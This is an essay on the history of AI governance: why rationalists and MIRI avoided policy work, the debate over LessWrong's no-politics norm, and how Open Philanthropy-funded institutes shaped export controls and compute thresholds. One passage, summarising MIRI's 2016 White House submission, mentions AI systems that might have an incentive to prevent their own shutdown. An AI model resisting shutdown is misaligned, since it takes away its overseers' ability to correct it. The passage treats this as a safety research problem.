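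On this view, telling a government that superintelligence is possible and would be decisive may amount to telling it to enter a race. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* accuses people who warned about AI of helping to inspire the founding of OpenAI and other companies, and of now persuading Western governments of the same two ideas. A related worry was that a slowdown would mostly restrain the United States and let others overtake it. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace argued for taking a slowdown seriously, and she put this worry first in a list of objections drawn from Scott Alexander.

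Each side does better by racing only if losing the race is about as bad as human extinction. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, argued that AI differs from an ordinary arms race because the eventual winner may be the AI. Suppose the chances of disaster are the same as before, but the United States counts a win as 100 points, a Chinese win as 50 and human extinction as zero. Going slowly is now the better choice for the United States whatever China does. If China goes slowly, the United States scores 67.5 points on average by going slowly and 63 by going fast. If China goes fast, the averages fall to 42 and 37.5.

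So a government that believes the whole warning has much less reason to race than one that remembers only how powerful the technology is. Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, had similarly argued that nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone, so everybody has an incentive to solve the problem. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, took hope from the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Still, an advocate can't control which part of the warning an official remembers, and the fear of starting a race was more reasonable than the fear that nobody would listen. It is also hard to hold both fears at once, since a government that ignores every warning will not start a race because of one.

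### No bill to vote for

If a senator had asked a rationalist in 2018 which AI bill to support, the rationalist might well have had no answer. People can know that a technology is dangerous without knowing what a law about it should say. Winning power or influence without knowing what to do with it is pointless at best, and may do harm if it leads to a bad law.

One LessWrong member asked others to describe a ban in enough detail to make it a law. If an office had to approve every program before anyone could run it, the whole technology industry would fight the proposal, and the office would need staff who could recognise dangerous code. If officials pursued offenders instead, they would mostly catch people who worked in public, and companies could move to a more permissive country. A law against AI that murders people would not stop a developer who believed their program was safe.

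As late as early 2023, according to a commenter in *Our current big stupid*, Yudkowsky thought that people who wanted to work on AI policy were hopelessly naive. He wanted them to try banning gain-of-function research first, so that they would learn how hard policy is. Gain-of-function research gives viruses or other organisms new abilities, sometimes making them more infectious or deadly. The American government paused funding for some of this research, then lifted the pause after three years. The reasoning is that if governments won't ban research that has few benefits and could start a pandemic, they won't ban something that makes companies rich.

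The comparison with gain-of-function research gives less reason for pessimism than it seems to. A defender of policy work replied that such research fell under an old and powerful agency, the National Institutes of Health, which did not like taking advice from outsiders. AI had no such agency, and officials kept asking experts what to do. The same person thought that if advanced AI required over a billion dollars, a regulator might have fewer than twenty companies to watch. That would make a rule about computing power much easier to enforce than a rule about code. *Our current big stupid* likewise suggested studying the supply of AI chips, because it is easier to keep a country from getting chips than to keep its scientists from thinking.

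Ideas of this kind were missing partly because few rationalists were looking for them. Alignment researchers had no solution either, but the community took that as a reason to do more research.

### A choice between two poor bets

A commenter in the same 2024 discussion tried to put Yudkowsky's change of mind into figures, offering them only as "something like" what he had believed. In this reconstruction, Yudkowsky at first put the chance of doom at 50 percent if people tried to solve alignment and 99 percent if they tried to get a ban without solving it. Later he put it at 99 percent for alignment and 95 percent for a ban.

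In this account, alignment work at first offers a 50 percent chance of survival and work on a ban offers 1 percent. Later, alignment work offers 1 percent and work on a ban offers 5 percent. Yudkowsky could have switched without becoming hopeful about governments, because the chance from a ban rose by only four percentage points while the chance from alignment fell by 49. The commenter added that someone could start from the same numbers and reach the opposite conclusion. If Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, came to think that alignment work offered a 90 percent chance of survival, Turner would sensibly go on publishing technical papers.

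Another commenter replied that the dates and numbers were wrong. This person thought that by early 2023 Yudkowsky's figure for doom under alignment was far above 50 percent, and probably nearer 98. Yudkowsky had published his bleak essay *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, and drafts existed months earlier. The commenter traced the pessimism of MIRI's leaders to 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat a Go champion, and said that it had deepened when their research agenda collapsed in 2019.

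If the reply is right, despair about alignment can't explain the timing by itself. Someone who gives alignment a 2 percent chance of success and a ban 1 percent will stay with alignment, even in despair. They will switch only if they come to give a ban more than 2 percent, so something must also have improved the odds of a ban. In this calculation the two kinds of work are alternatives, but a ban could also give alignment researchers the years they lacked.

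### Admissions of too much pessimism

In late 2023, during a LessWrong discussion about honesty in AI policy work, a participant who worked at OpenAI wrote that "doomers" had been far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT. The participant reported having predicted this beforehand, in discussions with Yudkowsky and others, and thought doomers still hadn't learned enough from the mistake. The participant argued that they should also become less confident in their own theories, in a fast takeoff and in a high chance of doom, but admitted having been too pessimistic about OpenAI's strategy of releasing its models gradually.

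Another participant accepted the charge about governance, at least for the years from about 2018 to 2021. At the time, this person had objected mainly that no available policy seemed likely to help. Effective altruists were seeking positions of power but, as far as the participant could tell, weren't admitting to themselves that they had no policies to carry out. The participant still stood by that criticism. The participant had also believed that nothing would shake people out of business as usual, but gave up that belief because some developments had alarmed many people.

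The same participant resolved to put less trust in Yudkowsky's rhetoric about how the world works when he did not back it with clearly explained models. They had earlier spent several years recruiting for a secret research programme without knowing enough to judge its quality, because they were deferring to someone who was deferring to Yudkowsky. This is only one person's account, but if many others deferred in the same way, the pessimism of a few people at MIRI could have kept many more people out of policy, even without a forum rule.

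The participant who made this admission also thought it was too early to tell how much pessimism had been justified, because governments might still intervene in ways that made things catastrophically worse.

*Our current big stupid* complains that from 2013 to 2023, people who feared AI tried to stop others from building it by researching how to build it. It says they thought it gauche to ask governments for a ban, and were unprepared when the public turned out to be fairly receptive. A commenter objected that hardly anyone expected general AI soon before ChatGPT, so nobody could reasonably have expected politicians to care. That may well be true of passing a law in 2015, but people could have studied chip factories or drafted a treaty that year without any politician's interest.

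## Whether the rule explains the absence from policy

LessWrong's no-politics rule mainly concerned party disputes, so someone could have posted a draft AI treaty there in 2015 without breaking it. If the rule kept rationalists out of policy, it probably did so indirectly, by changing how they thought or who joined them. Calling the rule a cause means claiming that people with the same fears and forecasts would have done noticeably more policy work without it.

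### Critch's argument

Andrew Critch makes the most careful case for an indirect effect in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021). He had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality and worked as a research fellow at MIRI, according to a biographical page on LessWrong, *Andrew Critch*.

Critch wanted researchers to study what happens when many AIs serve many people with different aims, such as two rival companies whose AIs negotiate with each other. He was not writing about lobbying. He had found it much harder to interest LessWrong's readers in this research than to interest AI researchers with no ties to the community. Some readers told him in private that if people so careful about reasoning ignored the subject, it was probably unimportant. Critch thought the community was biased, partly because of the 2007 essay.

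Critch agreed that Yudkowsky had not told anyone to be apolitical. But Yudkowsky began by warning that people "go funny in the head" when they talk about politics, and Critch argued that readers who doubted themselves might therefore avoid the subject. They would then get no practice and become worse at it, and the community would attract and keep people who disliked politics. To show how far the essay had spread, Critch borrowed the h-index, a measure of scientists' influence, and counted 32 posts that cited the essay and had at least 32 points each. This shows that many people read the essay, but some writers, such as thomblake, cited it to disagree with it.

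In the comments Critch added a psychological explanation:

1. People in the community are very afraid of manipulation.
2. They experience attempts to shift the balance of power as manipulation, and react with fear, disgust or anger.
3. To avoid those feelings, they also stop thinking about how power works and what would be the best thing to do about it.
4. Together with other influences, such as the essay, this leaves the community thinking too little about power.

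Critch had little evidence for these steps. At least five people he respected had told him they found it hard to think about subjects on which friends or co-workers disagreed with them. That gives the third step some support, although disagreement is not the same as manipulation. He called his remarks on the essay partly speculation, and said he was more confident that the weakness existed than in his explanation of it. He also thought the fear did some good, since it made people care about reasoning well, which had made them better than most AI researchers at thinking about power.

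### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, replied that Critch was lumping two activities together. One is thinking about conflict and how it affects everyone's ability to get what they want. The other is working out how to shift the balance of power and trying to do so. Asking how the United States and China could check that both were keeping an agreement is an example of the first, and trying to make sure that the United States gets the most powerful AI first is an example of the second. Christiano thought people who worked on alignment did an unusual amount of thinking about conflict and made unusually few attempts to shift power.

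He roughly estimated that under 2 percent of the work at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, seemed to concern situations with many AIs, compared with 10 to 20 percent of the work among rationalists and effective altruists. He was counting work on game theory between AIs, methods of reaching bargains, and designs that would let one organisation reassure another about its AI. Rationalists and effective altruists did this work even though many of them expected a single AI to dominate, which would make bargaining between AIs matter less. He also thought the two communities were nearly as interested in AI governance as in technical alignment work.

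Christiano argued that the causes on Critch's list would mostly discourage people from joining struggles for power. Members brought up the 2007 essay when somebody started a political fight on the forum, but not when somebody predicted that other people's political fights would destroy the world. People who disliked doing politics might also come to dislike thinking about it, but Critch had not shown that they did.

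He added that he had avoided the subject deliberately. He preferred work that would benefit nearly everyone, above all preventing disasters in which nobody gets what they want. In his experience, arguments about who should have power derailed conversations about alignment perhaps ten times as often as discussions of conflict did. He was happy for others to take up those arguments, but wanted to protect alignment as a separate project.

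His percentages are only impressions, and comparing shares favors a small group with a special interest. NeurIPS published about 1,900 papers that year, so even 2 percent would be 38 papers. The figures are also weak evidence about involvement in government, since a researcher could publish on bargaining between AIs for ten years without learning how a bill gets through a committee. Lobbying for a law usually means trying to change who has power over whom, and Christiano agreed that the community avoided this. He and Critch therefore disagreed mainly about why rationalists avoided government policy. Critch suspected fear, while Christiano said that he, at least, had chosen to stay away.

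Critch accepted that the community did better than the average AI researcher, but thought this was the wrong comparison. He argued that the people most skilled at shifting the balance of power would shape the future, and that rationalists were well behind them. A programmer who understands bargaining theory, for example, may still lose to a lobbyist who knows which senators owe favours. Critch thought rationalists also tended to look down on people with such skills.

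Critch did not measure the gap, but one commenter found a sign of it when searching LessWrong for "confidence building measures". Diplomats use this term for steps that make rivals less nervous of each other, such as giving notice of military exercises. The search returned five mentions, of which two were the commenter's own and two were incidental.

Other replies suggested that aversion to politics mattered less. One researcher disagreed with Critch about particular arguments and doubted that a general dislike of political thinking could easily explain the disagreement. Another knew that power mattered but had chosen to specialise in alignment, and left questions about power to groups like the Centre for the Governance of AI unless they asked for advice. People can be wrong about their own motives, but dividing up the work is an ordinary reason to stay out of policy, even for people who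 don't fear politics.

Two criticisms by the researcher Richard Ngo only partly fit Critch's explanation. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he wrote that rationalists and effective altruists dislike thinking about how incentives and power skew their own judgement. But in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, written while he worked at OpenAI, he called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. If both criticisms are right, people were seeking power without thinking clearly about it, whereas Critch's explanation starts with people who are reluctant to seek it. However, the AI safety community is wider than LessWrong, so the power-seekers may not have been the forum's readers.

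### "Considered by whom?"

*Our current big stupid* complains that rationalists found it "gauche" to ask governments for a ban. That kind of embarrassment is a different obstacle from the one in the 2007 essay, which warned people that politics would damage their reasoning. A person can be embarrassed to call for a ban on AI without any rule against it.

The commenter who thought nobody could have expected politicians to care before ChatGPT asked whether the charge concerned rationalists or the public, since it was weird to raise the subject at all in those years. On this view, rationalists correctly judged how other people would react. The commenter also admitted that politics "isn't exactly our strong suit".

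Another asked why the growth of policy organisations after 2023 had not changed LessWrong's front page, and wondered whether members simply liked thinking about computer science more than policy. Someone who worked on policy said that people in government often can't share their thinking online, and that much of the governance field keeps to proposals inside the Overton window. The same person said that some policy specialists saw the forum as a place for people who were "kind of anti-government" and wanted to save the world with their clever technical friends.

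A defender of the forum answered that Scott Alexander, Robin Hanson and Zvi Mowshowitz were among the best thinkers on policy anywhere, and that they could hardly name a public place with a better history of discussing policy. The policy worker then softened the claim, saying that good policy posts existed but were rare compared with technical ones, so some serious policy people doubted that LessWrong's users had much to add. The defender had agreed that policy thinking on the forum had "a huge libertarian bent".

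The commenter who had tried to put Yudkowsky's change of mind into figures later explained that the earlier figures described Yudkowsky's beliefs in about 2015, because "everyone was already skeptical about policy" by then. If so, pessimism about governments was common among rationalists well before they lost hope in alignment research. The no-politics rule may still have had an effect, because people who avoid a subject have few chances to find out that their pessimism about it is mistaken.

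### What MIRI told the White House

In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the government should do about AI. It held four workshops and invited written answers to a list of questions, including some about safety and control. MIRI (2016) reported in its newsletter that it had attended the workshop on safety and control.

MIRI also submitted a written answer, mostly about technical research. It asked for work on how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, make them pursue those goals reliably, and make mistakes survivable, for example by designing a system with no incentive to prevent its own shutdown. To explain why goals are hard to specify, it pointed to tax codes, which often have effects nobody wanted.

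MIRI had less to say about policy, but it did take positions. It warned that engineers who are afraid of losing a race will cut corners on safety, so governments should encourage developers to cooperate, perhaps across companies and countries. It also recommended "against broad regulatory interventions", citing experts' uncertainty about the future of AI and the good that AI research could do in the near term, such as saving lives.

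MIRI, the institute closest to LessWrong, responded to a public request from the White House, considered regulation and advised against it. This counts against the view that rationalists were too averse to politics to deal with governments. Answering a public request is much easier than lobbying, and one document can't show what MIRI's staff did in other years. But if they had been keen on policy and only the rule had held them back, they would probably have asked for more when an official invited them to.

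The office's report came out that October. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes its conclusion that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". A government committee had accepted the view that general AI was at least decades away, and thought nearly the same policies would be right for now whether or not the fears were justified. But MIRI wanted research from the government most of all, and it called the result "very promising" because the office recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage their challenges.

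Other answers show how little support a restriction on AI would have had. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank with libertarian roots, said that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". President Obama told Wired that if general AI took three or five decades to arrive, later generations would be able to see it coming and figure it out.

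Even people who took superintelligence seriously asked for research. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book had made the danger widely known, proposed four technical topics that were ready for funding. Critch, then at MIRI, wanted AI researchers to learn the habits of computer security specialists, who spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. Neither called for limits on what companies could build, at least in the parts of their answers that MIRI reproduced.

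### Libertarians and mathematicians

MIRI's advice against regulation might reflect a libertarian dislike of government. *2022 Survey Results* reports that LessWrong's 2011 user survey drew 1,090 responses. About 32 percent of those who answered called themselves libertarians, 35 percent liberals, 27 percent socialists and 3 percent conservatives. Libertarians were far more common on the forum than in most places, but outnumbered about two to one by liberals and socialists together. Such labels are also imprecise. In a poll that offered twelve categories, only 9 percent chose the one for people who want a minimal state or none, while 31 percent chose one that grouped left libertarians with moderate liberals.

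The opinions of a few leaders may have mattered more than the average. Yudkowsky once wrote that regulators had a record of being too cautious, because a few visible deaths from too little regulation outweigh the many silent deaths from too much. Even so, libertarianism explains what rationalists wanted from governments better than it explains their absence from policy. Distrust of regulation did not keep the Niskanen Center's staff out of Washington. A libertarian who expects politicians to regulate any frightening new technology, and to do it badly, has a strong reason to be involved when they start.

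A taste for mathematics explains more of the absence. MIRI's research agenda began with one AI serving one person, and Critch pointed out that any good mathematical education teaches people to start with the simplest nontrivial case. He suspected that MIRI's friends then defended this starting point for too long. This was partly excusable, because in 2015 prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng were comparing worries about advanced AI to worries about overpopulation on Mars, and it seemed more urgent to insist that there was a problem at all.

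One commenter noticed that posts about voting theory were popular on LessWrong. Voting is a political subject, but voting theory consists largely of proofs. This suggests that members could enjoy politics in mathematical form but were less drawn to the daily work of policy, which consists of meetings and drafting. Another commenter thought rationalists tended to see political disputes as mistakes that patient discussion could correct, and so preferred not to believe that some are contests of power.

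MIRI's technical outlook is also older than the essay, since its founders first meant to build a superintelligence themselves. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. He wanted, among other things, to avoid giving people a motive to fight over how to set it up. Critch recalled that influential rationalists, and sometimes he himself, later avoided asking whose values an AI would serve, for fear of starting a contest between companies or states. Yudkowsky wrote that he had to defend a fragile sense of common purpose whenever someone asked "Friendly to who?", and partly blamed Elon Musk for destroying it. Avoiding the question was a deliberate strategy, and Yudkowsky was already worried about such a contest before he wrote the essay.

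These explanations overlap. If the rule drove away people who were good at politics, as Critch suggested, it would have made the community more mathematical than it already was. The rule could then have prolonged the community's absence from policy without having caused it in the first place.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation leads one to expect different people to have gone into policy first.

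| Explanation | Who should have gone first |
|---|---|
| The no-politics rule | People with the same fears who spent little time on LessWrong |
| Pessimistic forecasts | People who expected slower progress, or who had lost hope in alignment research |
| Libertarianism | The community's liberals and socialists |
| A taste for mathematics | Newcomers with other training |
| An unready public | Nearly everyone at once, after ChatGPT |

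Effective altruists helped build governance institutes from 2018. This fits the first row, and also the second, since many of them expected slower progress than Yudkowsky did. Luke Muehlhauser is harder to fit to either, because he knew the forum's customs and shared MIRI's doubts about elites but later funded governance work.

Interests on LessWrong changed early. The site's *AI Governance* page lists *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*, a post from 5 April 2022 with 679 points. It appeared more than six months before ChatGPT, so its author can't have been waiting for the public to be ready. It also appeared within days of Yudkowsky's declaration that survival was unattainable, which is consistent with despair about alignment pushing people towards other plans. This is only one post, and readers may have added many of its points later. But Raemon had set out the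 forum's conditions for political discussion only the year before, and those conditions did not stop members from upvoting the post.

Discussion of AI policy on the forum kept growing. In a 2025 thread, *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, Oliver Habryka classified the posts that members had filed under AI and found that 34 percent were clearly relevant to governance and another 12 percent were possibly relevant. By then Yudkowsky himself had called for a shutdown in a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. So a forum with a custom against party politics can discuss AI policy at length, though members may have applied the custom to AI policy more strictly in earlier years.

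A 2025 post, *The Only Option Left*, states the case against the rule more strongly than Critch did. It argues, with about 60 percent confidence, that rationalists took Yudkowsky's warning to mean "smart people don't touch politics" and then became worse at political reasoning. It would count avoidance as much less common if at least a fifth of LessWrong's front-page posts from 2020 to 2024 made political forecasts and scored them. It is good to name a test in advance, but this standard is strange because a forum could be full of draft treaties and still fail it. A failure also would not show that Yudkowsky's essay was the cause.

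Annual surveys asking the same members about their politics, forecasts and interest in policy work could have tested libertarianism's role. But the number of people who answered LessWrong's survey fell from more than 3,000 in 2016 to about 300 in 2017 and 61 in 2020, so responses were fewest in the years just before the community changed course.

Voting records from before April 2022 would be more useful. Suppose some authors posted the same work on LessWrong and the effective altruists' forum. If their technical posts typically got 40 points on both, but their AI policy posts got 38 on the effective altruists' forum and 15 on LessWrong, the quality of the writing could not explain the difference. It would suggest that LessWrong's readers were the cause, and comments citing the 2007 essay would help show whether those readers were following the rule or just preferred mathematics. Nobody can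 count the posts that members never wrote because they expected a bad reception, so a researcher would also have to ask the people who left for policy jobs whether LessWrong had put them off.

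## How funders and institutes built AI governance and chose its agenda

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder (since renamed Coefficient Giving), made a $55 million grant to a new think tank in Washington. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI until 2015, handled the grant. LessWrong became interested in policy only three years later. The think tank was one of a few institutes that turned AI governance into a profession while MIRI kept to technical research. Their founders shared many of the rationalists' fears, but they wanted governments to understand AI before regulating it, and did not set out to stop companies from training more powerful models.

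### An agenda from Oxford

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, came to AI governance from the study of international politics. At a conference of effective altruists in Boston in 2017, he said that superhuman AI would probably reach strategically important fields within several decades and could destabilise relations between countries, and he called for urgent research.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) traces its history to a group that Dafoe started at Yale in 2016. In 2018 it became a centre at Oxford, inside the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed. It had only five full-time researchers, according to *GovAI Annual Report 2018*. Open Philanthropy had recently awarded the whole institute £13.3 million, and the Future of Life Institute, another charity concerned with existential risk, had given $276,000. Dafoe's team gave six talks at effective altruist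 conferences that year.

Dafoe set out the new field's questions in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018). To show why they mattered, he asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory expects a breakthrough. With a big push, it could build AI with superhuman abilities in fields such as persuasion or cyber-operations within 6 to 24 months, but nobody knows which abilities will come first or how to make them safe. He asked what the laboratory should do and what governments should have prepared.

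He divided the research into three parts. The first covered the technology itself, including how fast it might improve. The second covered how companies and countries would compete over it. The third covered the institutions people would build if they could cooperate well enough, and he admitted that this part was the least developed.

Dafoe considered international control at some length. He described four kinds of body that might prevent or end a race between countries:

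1. An agency that sets safety standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance.
2. An agency that also checks compliance and authorises countries to punish violations, as the World Trade Organization does with trade.
3. An agency strong enough to enforce the rules itself.
4. An agency that holds a monopoly on the dangerous technology, as American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

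He also listed six conditions that make an agreement between countries more likely, and thought AI did worse than other fields on four of them. Countries would find it hard to agree on what compliance means and hard to check it, a country that trusts a cheat could lose badly, and cheating is tempting. He thought the other two conditions favored AI. Countries might come to see that an unrestricted race could destroy them all, and he considered relations between China and the West fairly cooperative compared with earlier arms races, though that now looks less true.

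By 2018, Dafoe was considering treaties and inspections for AI, seven years before MIRI drafted an agreement. But he had written a list of questions for scholars, not a draft treaty that diplomats could negotiate from.

GovAI left Oxford in 2021. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the centre left because Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the university would not let him hold both posts. Garfinkel became acting director and recruited an advisory board that included Dafoe and Helen Toner, who had helped set up the Washington think tank. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. Dafoe now directs work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, and GovAI still lists him as an affiliate.

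In 2026 GovAI has offices in Washington and London. Its full-time fellowships take more than a hundred people a year, and former fellows have worked in the US Senate, the Department of War, Britain's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and the leading AI companies. Training people may have become more important than GovAI's research, since an official who learned the subject there can use it every day, while a paper is useful only if someone reads it.

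### A think tank for Washington

Muehlhauser's grant created the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Muehlhauser (2019) announced it on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. In a field this small, $55 million was enough to create the country's largest AI policy center, according to Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*.

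CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, was one of the few people who could have satisfied both Open Philanthropy and the defence and intelligence community. He had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, worked in global health, and co-founded New Harvest, a charity that promotes animal products made without animals. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at a given cost. The people it consulted in defence and intelligence respected him. His founding team included a former CIA analyst, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, and Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate.

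Open Philanthropy expected officials to face growing demands to act on AI, and thought the details of their actions could matter enormously. It worried that people in national security cared too much about being ahead. A country with the best AI can still have an accident with it, and a rival that feels threatened may strike first or cut corners to catch up. Good advisers might alert officials to these dangers.

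The funder also worried that its grant could do harm. It thought heavy regulation of AI might be premature, and that CSET could bring it about by drawing attention to the subject. It made the grant partly because it believed CSET shared its caution. MIRI had similarly advised the White House against broad regulation in 2016. The funder's position shows that people could support AI policy work in 2019 without wanting strict laws.

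Open Philanthropy had written that it would reconsider its support if Matheny left. He went to the White House in early 2021. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $8 million that January and another $38.92 million over three years that August, which brought the total, with its earlier grant, to about $102 million. When CSET announced the August grant, it reported that it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports. Former staff were working at the National Security Council, the White House science office and in Congress.

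CSET is still about that size. Toner became its interim head in September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025), and Georgetown University's *Helen Toner* now lists her as executive director. She testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026.

### RAND and the Horizon fellows

In July 2022 Matheny became president of RAND, the research institute that had worked out much of America's nuclear strategy during the Cold War. Unlike CSET, which had to build an audience, RAND already had thousands of readers in government. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biological threats.

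The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which opened in 2022, supplied people who understood AI to offices that had none. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot had written GovAI's reading list on AI and international security and then worked at CSET. Horizon chooses people with technical knowledge, trains them and helps fund a year or two of work in a federal agency, congressional office or think tank. A senator's technology adviser may have to cover broadband, privacy and spectrum auctions as well as AI, so it helps to have another person who knows how language models are trained, especially if the senator's office doesn't have to pay their salary.

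In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023), Brendan Bordelon reported that fellows paid with Open Philanthropy's money were working in the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments and on congressional committees drafting AI rules. Critics told him that the network was drawing attention away from harms AI already caused, such as discrimination, and towards speculative catastrophes. They also suspected that licences for powerful AI would protect the leading companies, some of which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

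Outside money for congressional staff is not new. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. A fellow can't make a senator vote for anything but can choose which experts the senator hears from, so it is reasonable for the public to want to know who pays the fellow. Politico's headline went much further, claiming that a network had taken over Washington. Such a network would probably have got a law out of Congress, and this one had not.

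### From chip papers to export controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. This is the clearest case of the government adopting a policy that people in the new institutes had already argued for in print.

Under the department's original test, a company needed a licence for a chip that met two thresholds. The first was a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of trillions of operations the chip can do each second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The second was a speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, since it does 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and exchanges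 data at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then made a version for China that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, which didn't need a licence until officials changed the rule a year later.

CSET's researchers had been working towards controls of this kind since 2019. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Carrick Flynn argued that controls on general AI software would not work, because software is easy to copy, and that controls on chipmaking equipment were more likely to. Only a few companies, mostly in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, can make the most advanced machines. Saif Khan, also at CSET, mapped this supply chain in detail and urged the three countries to act together. Khan and Tarun Chhabra, another CSET fellow, then joined the National Security Council to work on technology.

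A second route was the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up in 2018 and which included Matheny as a member. In its final report of March 2021, the commission recommended that the United States coordinate with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced chipmaking machines from China. CSET noted later that year that the commission had cited CSET's research.

The papers, jobs and citations are on record, but we can only infer that the controls would have been weaker or later without them. The first Trump administration had already pressed the Dutch government to block sales of the most advanced machines to China, and had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from foreign chips made with American technology. Members of both parties wanted to be tougher on China. CSET probably had more influence on which machines and chips the officials chose than on whether they acted.

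It had even less influence on the rule's purpose. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The Commerce Department justified the rule by citing China's human rights abuses and its military, and did not mention superintelligence. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET partly because it thought officials cared too much about being ahead, but officials adopted the policy its grantees are best known for in order to stay ahead.

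The export controls have had mixed results for anyone who wants a treaty. Through them, the government learned to track the chips, and any limit on training would depend on that tracking. But the controls also gave China a strong reason to build its own supply, and made AI a bigger source of conflict with China, whose agreement a treaty most needs.

### The 10²⁶ threshold

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to tell the government about the training, how it protected the finished model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

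Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. So the order probably applied to no company when Biden signed it, and was meant for the next generation of models. It required companies to report what they were doing but not to get permission.

A very similar number had appeared that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung of GovAI and more than twenty co-authors, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper discussed how a law could identify the most dangerous models. It suggested the amount of computation as a simple criterion and gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example.

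The best evidence about who put the reporting rules into the order is Bordelon's December 2023 report in Politico that RAND had played a key part in drafting them. He relied on a researcher who knew about the drafting and on a recording of an internal RAND meeting. This is much stronger than the evidence on chips because people inside RAND were describing what they had done, although think tank staff have reason to exaggerate their influence when talking to each other. Nobody has shown who chose the figure. The officials may have taken it from Anderljung's paper, or both may have used the nearest round number above GPT-4.

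President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reporting but had not completed it. The order had been quick to obtain and was easy to revoke because neither step required a vote in Congress. California used the order's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model in the safety law it passed in September 2025.

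### Were the builders rationalists?

MIRI had other links to the new field besides Muehlhauser. In his research agenda, Dafoe thanked Yudkowsky and Soares for comments, conversations or related work, and named Muehlhauser in a shorter list of people he owed the most. He also cited Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms. Yudkowsky took his figures for that essay from a survey of 352 AI researchers that Dafoe ran with Katja Grace, who had worked at MIRI.

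The people who ran the institutes mostly came from outside the rationalist community. Dafoe was a political scientist and Matheny an intelligence official. Toner had degrees in chemical engineering and security studies. Several were close to effective altruism, which had its own conferences, funders and career advice, and none of them needed the approval of people on LessWrong to take a job in Washington. Rationalists supplied some of the ideas and at least one of the funders, but they did not run the field.

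The forecasts that Dafoe relied on also made long-term work on institutions look worthwhile, because anyone who believed them would expect to have time to train a generation of officials. In his survey with Grace, the typical respondent gave about a 10 percent chance that machines would outdo humans at every task within a decade, and a 25 percent chance within two.

Counting rationalists in Washington is also difficult because some of them did not want anyone to count them.

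### What officials heard about extinction

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, discussed this secrecy with Olivia Jimenez, who had recently moved to Washington. They were responding to Conjecture, an AI safety company that had accused many people in the field of lying about how worried they were. Jimenez had worked there for about half a year.

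Jimenez used to agree with that accusation, but her time in Washington had made her more sympathetic to the people accused. She had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they mentioned existential risk, and staffers had told her that the subject would be poorly received. It also took a long time to explain. If she had half an hour to recommend a policy, she was tempted to mention extinction briefly and then talk about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, an argument that was true and much closer to what officials already believed.

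She thought this did harm even if every sentence was accurate. People in AI governance tended to talk about balancing immense potential against immense risks, and no listener would guess that the speaker thought everyone might die. Officials might then put "catastrophic risk" in a press release without believing in it enough to do anything difficult. She wondered whether to begin meetings by saying that she was deeply concerned about human extinction within a decade, but she also knew that people who sound grave can be mocked and dismissed.

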